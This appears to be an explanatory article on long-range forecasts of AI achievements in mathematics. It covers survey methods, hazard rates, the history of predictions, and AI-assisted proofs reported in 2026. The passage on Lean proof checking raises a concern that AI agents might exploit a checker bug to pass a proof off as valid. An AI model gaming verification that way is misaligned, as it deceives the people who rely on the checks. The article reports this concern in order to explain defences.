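# Long-range forecasts of AI milestones: predictions about mathematics by 2050 and why their timing is hard to judge

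## What a long-range milestone forecast says

A long-range AI forecast is a prediction, made at least ten years ahead, of when machines will first reach a specified milestone. People have made such forecasts about mathematics since the 1950s. Mathematics suits this kind of forecasting because mathematicians keep lists of famous unsolved problems and mostly agree on what would count as a solution.

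*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from October 2023 in which AI researchers estimated when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, could "solve one without more input from humans". Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2050, 27 years after the survey. Less than three years after the survey, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled a famous question about the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude, the company's AI model.

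The two dates alone are not enough to show that the researchers were wrong by 24 years, though their forecast may have been badly wrong.

### One date, many forecasts

To forecast whether an AI system will solve one of the famous problems by the end of 2050, a forecaster gives a single probability, such as 50%, and the outcome will be known in 2051. Forecasting when it will happen requires a probability like this for every year.

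The milestone is the achievement being forecast, and the horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it concerns (27 years for a forecast made in 2023 about 2050). The arrival distribution is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives that the milestone will have arrived by 2030, by 2031, by 2032 and so on. The curve of these probabilities can only rise or stay level. It need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may think the milestone might never arrive. The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

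Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through the three points, and then averaged everyone's curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2050, which may not be the year any one respondent would have given. The curves can also be very wide. In the same survey, the pooled forecast for machines that outperform people at every task gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

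The hazard rate is a useful way to see what a median leaves out. It is the chance that the milestone arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a famous problem has a 3% chance of falling in any given year, and that this never changes. The chance that it survives one year is 0.97, the chance that it survives two is 0.97 × 0.97, and the chance that it falls within *n* years is

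1 − 0.97ⁿ.

Over 25 years this comes to about 53%. The cumulative probability passes 50% during the 23rd year, so the median date is about 23 years away.

This forecaster's most likely year for the solution is nevertheless the next one, which has a 3% chance. The year after has a 2.91% chance, because the problem must first survive the next year, and every later year has less. If ten years go by without a solution, the median is still 23 years away. Forecasts that have put a technology twenty years off for the past fifty years may therefore reflect a consistent belief in a constant hazard. Few people could explain why they believe the hazard is 4% and not 2%, but the median is 17 years away at 4% and 34 years away at 2%.

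A constant hazard is a strange assumption for AI because the systems keep improving. A second forecaster might instead start with a hazard of 0.25% in the first year and add 0.25 percentage points every year after that. The two forecasters would give the same median year.

| Chance that the milestone arrives within | Constant hazard of 3% | Hazard rising by 0.25 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8.7% | 1.5% |
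| 10 years | 26.3% | 13.0% |
| 23 years | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| 25 years | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| 50 years | 78.2% | 96.4% |

The first forecaster gave the problem roughly a one in eleven chance of being solved in the third year, and the second gave it closer to one in seventy. If it is solved that year, the result counts much more against the second forecast.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2023 survey. If the yearly chance stays constant until the milestone is reached, even odds over 27 years means about 2.5% a year, or about 7% over the first three years. Events with a 7% chance happen often, so how much what happened in 2026 counts against the survey depends on how much probability the researchers had placed on the first few years. That can't be inferred from the 2050 date.

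The dates respondents give also depend on the wording of the question. This survey's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, required only that the task be "feasible". This meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, even if none did. If the September 2026 proof counts, the milestone arguably arrived as early as autumn 2025, though nobody could have known it then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked, reports that framing the same definition differently can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, about half the horizon of the 2050 forecast.

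### Conjectures, proofs and formal proofs

"Solve" has a stricter meaning in mathematics than elsewhere. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but nobody has proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted starting points to the statement and covers every case. Computers can test a claim about whole numbers on a trillion examples without proving it, because infinitely many remain.

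A short proof shows the difference by covering every whole number above one in a few sentences. It proves that each of these numbers has a prime divisor, where a prime is a whole number above one that is divisible only by itself and one. If a number is prime, it is its own prime divisor. If it isn't, a smaller number above one divides it, and the same reasoning applies to that number. The numbers cannot shrink forever, so this process must end at a prime, which also divides the original number.

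Published proofs can run to dozens or hundreds of pages, and their authors skip steps that they expect experts to fill in, which sometimes proves impossible. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, some 350 years after the theorem was first stated, but a reviewer found a gap that took more than a year to close.

A formal proof removes this kind of doubt. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking. Hales lists Fermat's Last Theorem among the theorems that now have formal proofs.

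Most mathematicians use Lean for this. Lean's home page shows a proof of the prime-divisor theorem above in about ten lines of code. Larger proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean. A small program called the kernel must check every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers also advise exporting a proof and running it through several independently written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. In 2026, some people worried that AI agents would find and exploit such a bug instead of producing a valid proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof of correctness.

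A computer can verify a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four checks that volunteers made within a day of Alpöge's release. They confirmed that the formal statement means what number theorists mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that the logic holds up under several checkers. Only the first check needs human judgment, from someone who knows the field. It was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. A result about a newly invented object would have no such vetted statement.

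A formal proof also doesn't have to explain anything. Alpöge's is 17 million lines long, and he released no readable paper with it. Mathematicians can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why.

The best-known list of targets is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named on 24 May 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each. They are the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem, the P versus NP problem, the Poincaré conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. In lay terms, it concerns how the primes are spread among the other numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the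 equations of motion stop making sense. The only problem solved before 2026 was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s.

### What counts as a major contribution

Forecasters often write about machines making "major contributions to mathematics", and the phrase covers at least four different achievements.

The most modest milestone is helping a human prove something. Alpöge's work is at or near this level. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who describes months of repeated sessions in which an expert guided Claude. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the credit belongs to the expert, and those involved might also find it hard.

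The 2023 question described AI proving a known problem alone, and OpenAI's proof comes much closer to that. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first of them started work. People still picked the targets. OpenAI's staff had heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and pointed the model at all six that were officially open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), so even a one-week horizon didn't make the staff's forecast accurate.

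Choosing worthwhile questions is a different skill from answering them. Bernhard Riemann never proved the hypothesis that bears his name, but he noticed that the irregular pattern of the primes is tied to the behaviour of a certain function, and his conjecture about that function has occupied number theorists for more than 160 years. A machine that could only solve problems other people posed would not have made that contribution, however fast it worked.

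Mathematics also involves building new theory, meaning the definitions and methods that later mathematicians think with. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites by way of Kakaes, observed that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Using that much existing theory is an achievement, but people will have to study the code to learn whether the proof also contains new theory, and they had barely begun by December 2026.

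*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". That judgment does not extend to posing questions or building theories, though these need not be decades away just because proving came first. They need separate forecasts, with separate hazard rates, and those forecasts will be much harder to resolve. Volunteers certified the Riemann proof in a day, but the worth of a question or a theory becomes clear only from what other people do with it, which can take a generation. A machine might build an important theory in 2030 and nobody would be able to say so with confidence until 2050.

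### How people make and judge a forecast

A forecaster trying to date such a milestone first checks what AI systems can already do, since many published predictions are about things that have already happened. The forecaster then consults the opinions of people who build the systems and the record of what their predecessors predicted. Neither step requires a theory of how milestones arrive.

Some forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. For example, the number of famous problems mathematicians have solved per decade gives a hazard rate directly, if machines solve problems at roughly the human pace. Forecasters who extrapolate trends don't need that assumption. They take a measured series, typically scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for testing AI systems), and extend it to a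 future date. Others pool the judgments of expert panels, users of prediction platforms, or superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

Nobody can score a forecast until someone has applied the resolution criteria and ruled on whether the milestone has arrived. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 7% and saw the event happen scores 0.93², or about 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. But a single score is weak evidence of skill. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events come true, matters more, and measuring it takes many resolved forecasts. Sarma and colleagues found that the field has too few, so a forecaster deciding which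 predictions for 2050 are still open, and how far to trust them, has very little track record to go on.

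## What AI had done in mathematics by December 2026

In July 2025, the best AI systems were about as good as gifted teenagers at solving problems with known answers. By November 2026, AI systems had settled, or helped people settle, some of the oldest open questions in mathematics. Anyone judging an old forecast has to consider each result separately, because people contributed far more to some than to others, and some proofs have been checked much more than others.

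### Contest problems, 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. The Olympiad's graders marked the Google DeepMind model's solutions, and OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's solutions.

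The Putnam contest, for university students in the United States and Canada, is harder. Entrants have six hours for twelve problems, and a typical entrant scores only a few points out of 120. In December 2025, a system built by the start-up Axiom produced Lean proofs for all twelve problems, but it finished some of them after the students' time had run out.

These problems were new, but none of them was open. The setters and anyone attempting a problem knew that it had a solution short enough for a student to find in an hour or so. An open problem comes with no such assurance, because the conjecture might be false or its shortest proof might be a thousand pages long.

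### Three open problems, April to July 2026

In 1966, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. It is now number 1196 in an online collection of Erdős's problems. If each member *n* has weight 1/(*n* log *n*) and every member is very large, can the total weight be noticeably more than 1? A proof from April 2026 shows that it can't. The mathematicians who wrote it up credited several AI systems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), a review of AI use in mathematics papers, lists GPT-5.4 Pro first among them. It also lists Gauss, a system that writes Lean proofs, so a formal check probably accompanied the written proof. The list doesn't show how people and models divided the work.

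The next result, which was better known, concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1, for one fixed ε > 0. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives ε as about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for its version of the construction. With an ε that small, the formula guarantees twice as many pairs as points only when the number of points has roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits or more. This still disproves the conjecture,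 because the conjecture ruled out every fixed ε > 0.

The construction uses number fields, which are number systems made by adding the roots of a polynomial to the fractions. Adding an element of size 1 to a point moves it one unit, so points taken from a field with many such elements form many pairs one unit apart. Erdős's grid corresponds to one simple field. The model's new idea was to use an infinite sequence of increasingly large fields, in which the number of these elements grows fast enough to give more such pairs than the grid does for the same number of points.

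The model generated the mathematics of this argument "in one shot", according to Alon and colleagues, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version, which includes a simplification that Will Sawin found after reading the original. They note that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was resolved on 19 July. It concerns rules that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another rule of the same kind will undo the first.

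Levent Alpöge, who would release the Riemann proof four months later, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. Several independent mathematicians soon verified the result. The difficulty lay in finding the counterexample, since anyone with algebra software can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The counterexample does not settle the two-variable case.

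### How many problems, out of how many attempts?

Famous cases give little idea of how often AI succeeds. Jin and colleagues tried to survey the whole field by collecting all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They had a language model fill in a questionnaire about each paper, based on the authors' disclosures. In 1,712 papers, the authors reported substantive AI use, meaning help with the mathematics and not just with prose, code or references. The share of such papers rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August.

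Those 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. Going by the authors' descriptions, the language model labelled 329 as proved and 181 as disproved, a total of 510, or 71%. It labelled 93 as partly solved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear.

Mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem they worked on for a month without result, so the sample leaves out most failures and the 71% is not a success rate.

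AI may have solved fewer than 510 problems that were open until 2026. Jin and colleagues warn that their labels do not verify the mathematics or rule out overlap with earlier work, and their list of the fifty oldest resolved problems includes some that were solved earlier. The first entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, proposed in 1913, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, so the 2026 paper presumably formalized a known proof. The list also includes Erdős's primitive set conjecture, which Jared Lichtman had proved in 2022, and it counts the sum-product conjecture twice because two papers disproved it.

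Still, many of the other entries look like real advances on problems specialists cared about. One is the cycle double cover conjecture of 1973, about whether closed loops can cover certain networks so that every link lies in exactly two loops. Only 329 of the 717 records date the problem. Of these problems, 92 date from before 2000 and 36 from 2026.

A fixed set of problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones AI can solve, gives a less biased success rate because it includes the failures. The First Proof project gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and independent experts passed solutions to seven, though ten problems is a tiny sample.

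### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. The mathematician Jean Leray proved in 1934 that they always have solutions in a generalized sense. For about ninety years after that, mathematicians did not know whether those solutions always stay smooth.

OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. It describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. Proving any one of the four statements in the official prize problem would settle it, and OpenAI proved the two that allow such a force. A proof that the speed can grow without limit with no outside force would be a stronger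 result.

Most of what is known about how the proof was found comes from OpenAI's own account, which Willison quotes. Staff launched the effort on 1 September. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem in which solutions stay smooth, and other groups the versions in which solutions break down. They also set the agents some "easier" problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Nearly 100 agents settled the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours.

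After that success, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems onto Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's published model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

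The people involved managed the search by deciding where to put the effort and passing on whatever had worked. OpenAI credits them with none of the mathematical ideas, but they, not the agents, made the good choice to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), whose title refers to a dispute with two mathematicians working on related problems. That figure is consistent with the amount of text generated. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) generated across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or roughly $6.5 million. OpenAI's own cost of running the unreleased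 model may have differed from these estimates.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof was, if it held up, the most important an AI model had found by a significant margin. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the two mathematicians in the credit dispute, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

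The October results each took far less computing. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results, on problems of many kinds and ages. Almost all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

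Unlike most announcements of AI mathematics, this release includes an approximate number of attempts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one attempt in eleven led to a published family of results. The ratio is crude, because a family may cover more than one problem and some of the results are partial progress. It is still far below seven in ten, and the gap reflects differences in the problems chosen as much as differences in the models.

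About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Neal McBurnett downloaded all of that code and found it internally consistent, but he did not check whether each formal statement matched the problem it was meant to solve (*After the heroes*, 2026). People have to check the other manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

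### November 2026

There are 25 primes up to 100, and primes become rarer among larger numbers. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis, if true, would limit how far the true count can differ from the estimate. Riemann linked the primes to the zeta function, and the size of the error depends on that function's zeros, the points where it equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

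AI had already made some progress on this in August. Claude was asked to attack the hypothesis itself and failed, but in the attempt it proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line and are simple (not repeated), up from the previous best of 41.6%. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the argument, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work and that its human minders did little more than encourage it. Number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the full hypothesis. Even a result of 100% would not have proved it, because a vanishingly small share of the infinitely many zeros could still lie elsewhere.

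Three months later, Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalization to a wider family of functions. The formal check was unusually thorough. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, and two of the programs that checked it come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

The human role is harder to determine than in any of the earlier cases. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

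Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Claude did not solve it alone, but the months of expert guidance it received do not show that the guidance was necessary. To test that, someone would have to give the same model the problem without Alpöge and see how far it got.

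On 24 November OpenAI released three more results on old problems in computing and optimization. One concerns multiplying large square grids of numbers, called matrices. With the schoolbook method, doubling the side of the grid multiplies the work by 2³, or 8. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that the exponent could be smaller than 3, and decades of work had lowered it to about 2.37. The AI-generated proof shows that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling the side multiplies the work by about 4.8. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it independently. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the November paper proves that no method can do better and includes a Lean formalization of the exponent.

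Another result concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed a simple limit on how many edges you must walk along to get from one corner to another, and in 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that exceeds it. The weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which remained open, says that the length of the walk grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI's AI-generated disproof of it passed Lean's checks. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI's third result solves the other by giving an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

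### Which kinds of contribution these were

The 2026 results clearly fit two of the four meanings of "major contribution": helping a person prove something and solving a known problem alone. The 2025 contest scores don't fit any of them.

| Problem | Years open | Outcome | Who found the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | 60 | Proved | People and AI, division unclear |
| Unit distance conjecture | 80 | Disproved | AI |
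| Jacobian conjecture | 87 | Disproved | AI with one mathematician |
| Navier–Stokes | About 90 | Singularity proved | AI, with staff directing the search |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | Proved | AI with one mathematician |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | 57 | Exactly 9/4 | AI |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | 69, from Hirsch's original version | Disproved | AI |

The unit distance result is the clearest example of AI proving something alone, and AI seems to have proved most of the October results alone too. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes result, unless managing the search counts as mathematical help.

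Several of the best-known results disprove something people had hoped was true. A single counterexample can be enough to do this, and a system that can try thousands of constructions has an advantage in looking for one. The pattern may partly reflect which results became famous, since proofs outnumber disproofs by 329 to 181 in the records that Jin and colleagues collected. The Riemann hypothesis is also a reason not to conclude that AI is only good at finding counterexamples.

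Evidence that AI can choose worthwhile questions is thin. Among the 1,712 papers with substantive AI use, authors reported help with formulating problems in 146 and with constructing proofs in 1,225. Claude's August theorem on the zeta function comes a little closer, because the model was supposed to prove something else and identified a by-product as worth writing up. Mathematicians also find results this way, but it falls well short of posing a question that occupies other people for decades.

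Examples of AI creating new theory are even harder to find. Alon and colleagues trace most ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier work in number theory, and the model added a way to use them on a problem in geometry. Human mathematicians have built careers on combinations like that, but the proof applies existing theory rather than creating a new one.

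## Predictions by AI researchers, from 1958 to the surveys

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made the best-known early forecast about machines and mathematics. Simon presented it in a talk in 1957, and they published it in 1958. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would become world chess champion and write music that critics would take seriously. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints these predictions.

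They had some reason for confidence. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. But those theorems were elementary, and people had proved all of them decades before. A writer for Fortune (1958) was more cautious and thought it possible that a computer "someday will discover and prove a brand-new mathematical theorem", a forecast that can never be shown wrong because it has no date.

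Simon and Newell's ten years ended in 1968 without an important theorem from a computer, and their chess prediction didn't come true until 1997. When the mathematical prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that several good mathematicians had failed to solve. Counting that result would make the prediction about 28 years late. Anyone who finds it too minor might instead count the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, which would make the prediction 58 years late.

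Forecasts like theirs gave AI researchers a lasting reputation for promising too much. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original texts for Open Philanthropy, a research funder, and found the reputation only partly deserved. Researchers were indeed optimistic, most of all between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be ready to take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 his date was 24 years away, as he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994.

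Some of the most quoted predictions sound wilder in retelling than they were. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", which is a reason to doubt its quotations.

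The famous optimists weren't typical of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group was right, since no computer had reached that level by 2022. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, compares Michie's survey with six public predictions from before 1980 and concludes that the survey respondents were more pessimistic. People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* very roughly estimates that the resulting gap between public statements and surveys is less than a decade.

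In 1963, however, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies "more often than not, are far too conservative".

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away against 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that both groups favour dates 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough for the work to matter but too distant for anyone to hold the predictor to the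 date.

They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses an edited version of the same collection, shows almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait for AI.

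People instead remembered Armstrong and Sotala's result that expert predictions looked just like non-expert ones, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. If that were true, asking AI researchers for dates would be pointless.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore be classed as a non-expert, while one who offered only a hunch would be classed as an expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake.

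Armstrong then redid the count with better categories. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. So predicted dates do vary with profession, and perhaps with expertise. The tendency to choose a date about twenty years away remains, but it is much weaker among other AI researchers, the group that the later surveys questioned.

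The collection has other weaknesses. Muehlhauser examined 65 of the predictions and found that about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Patterns in such a sample are poor evidence about the profession as a whole. The comparison with failed predictions is also biased toward short horizons, because a prediction made in 1990 could only have failed by 2012 if its date was less than 22 years away. Finally, forecasters may keep predicting the same wait simply because they believe in a constant hazard rate, meaning that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already.

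Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out. They also distinguish grind, which is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. Managers can predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They asked how anyone would estimate when somebody would prove it, and observed that mathematicians seldom try.

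### How the surveys produce a date

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organizers choose whom to ask instead of collecting predictions people volunteer. Three large surveys asked nearly the same questions of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the second. The third is the October 2023 survey that produced the 2050 date for a famous open problem.

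| Survey | Whom the organizers invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran another survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They went back to people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them individually. But they had reworded many of the questions, so most of the 2019 dates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

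In the three main surveys, each respondent saw only a few randomly chosen milestones and made three estimates for each. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

The analysts then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. A gamma curve rises smoothly and has two adjustable numbers, one that sets its shape and one that stretches it along the time axis. The analysts chose the numbers that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually misses the points slightly.

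The gap between a fitted curve and a respondent's answers can matter. In 2016, the median answers to one of the mathematics questions were 10% after 10 years, 50% after 50 years and 90% after 90 years. For a person who gave those answers, the best-fitting gamma curve assigns only about 3% to the first ten years. The fit barely changes the median date, but it understates how much respondents expected an early arrival. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so the method has no natural way to represent someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive. When respondents in 2023 answered "never", the analysts entered 100 million years.

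The analysts combined the responses by averaging the probabilities from all the curves at each future year, then took the median date from the averaged curve. This isn't the same as averaging people's dates. Suppose half of the respondents are sure a milestone will arrive within 20 years, and the other half are sure it will take at least 60. The averaged curve reaches 50% by year 20 and stays there until year 60. Adding one respondent to the late group rather than the early group would move the median by four decades. Real answers are more spread out than this, but the median of a divided group can still depend heavily on a few respondents.

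Forecasts differed by region. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task within 30 years, against 74 years for those who had studied in North America. In 2023, respondents from Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Who replied also matters. In 2023, researchers working in industry were only 61% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and they were the most likely to have seen unreleased systems. Grace and colleagues found that most such traits had little effect on the dates people gave for human-level AI, which reduces the concern about who replied but does not remove it.

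### The mathematics questions, and what happened

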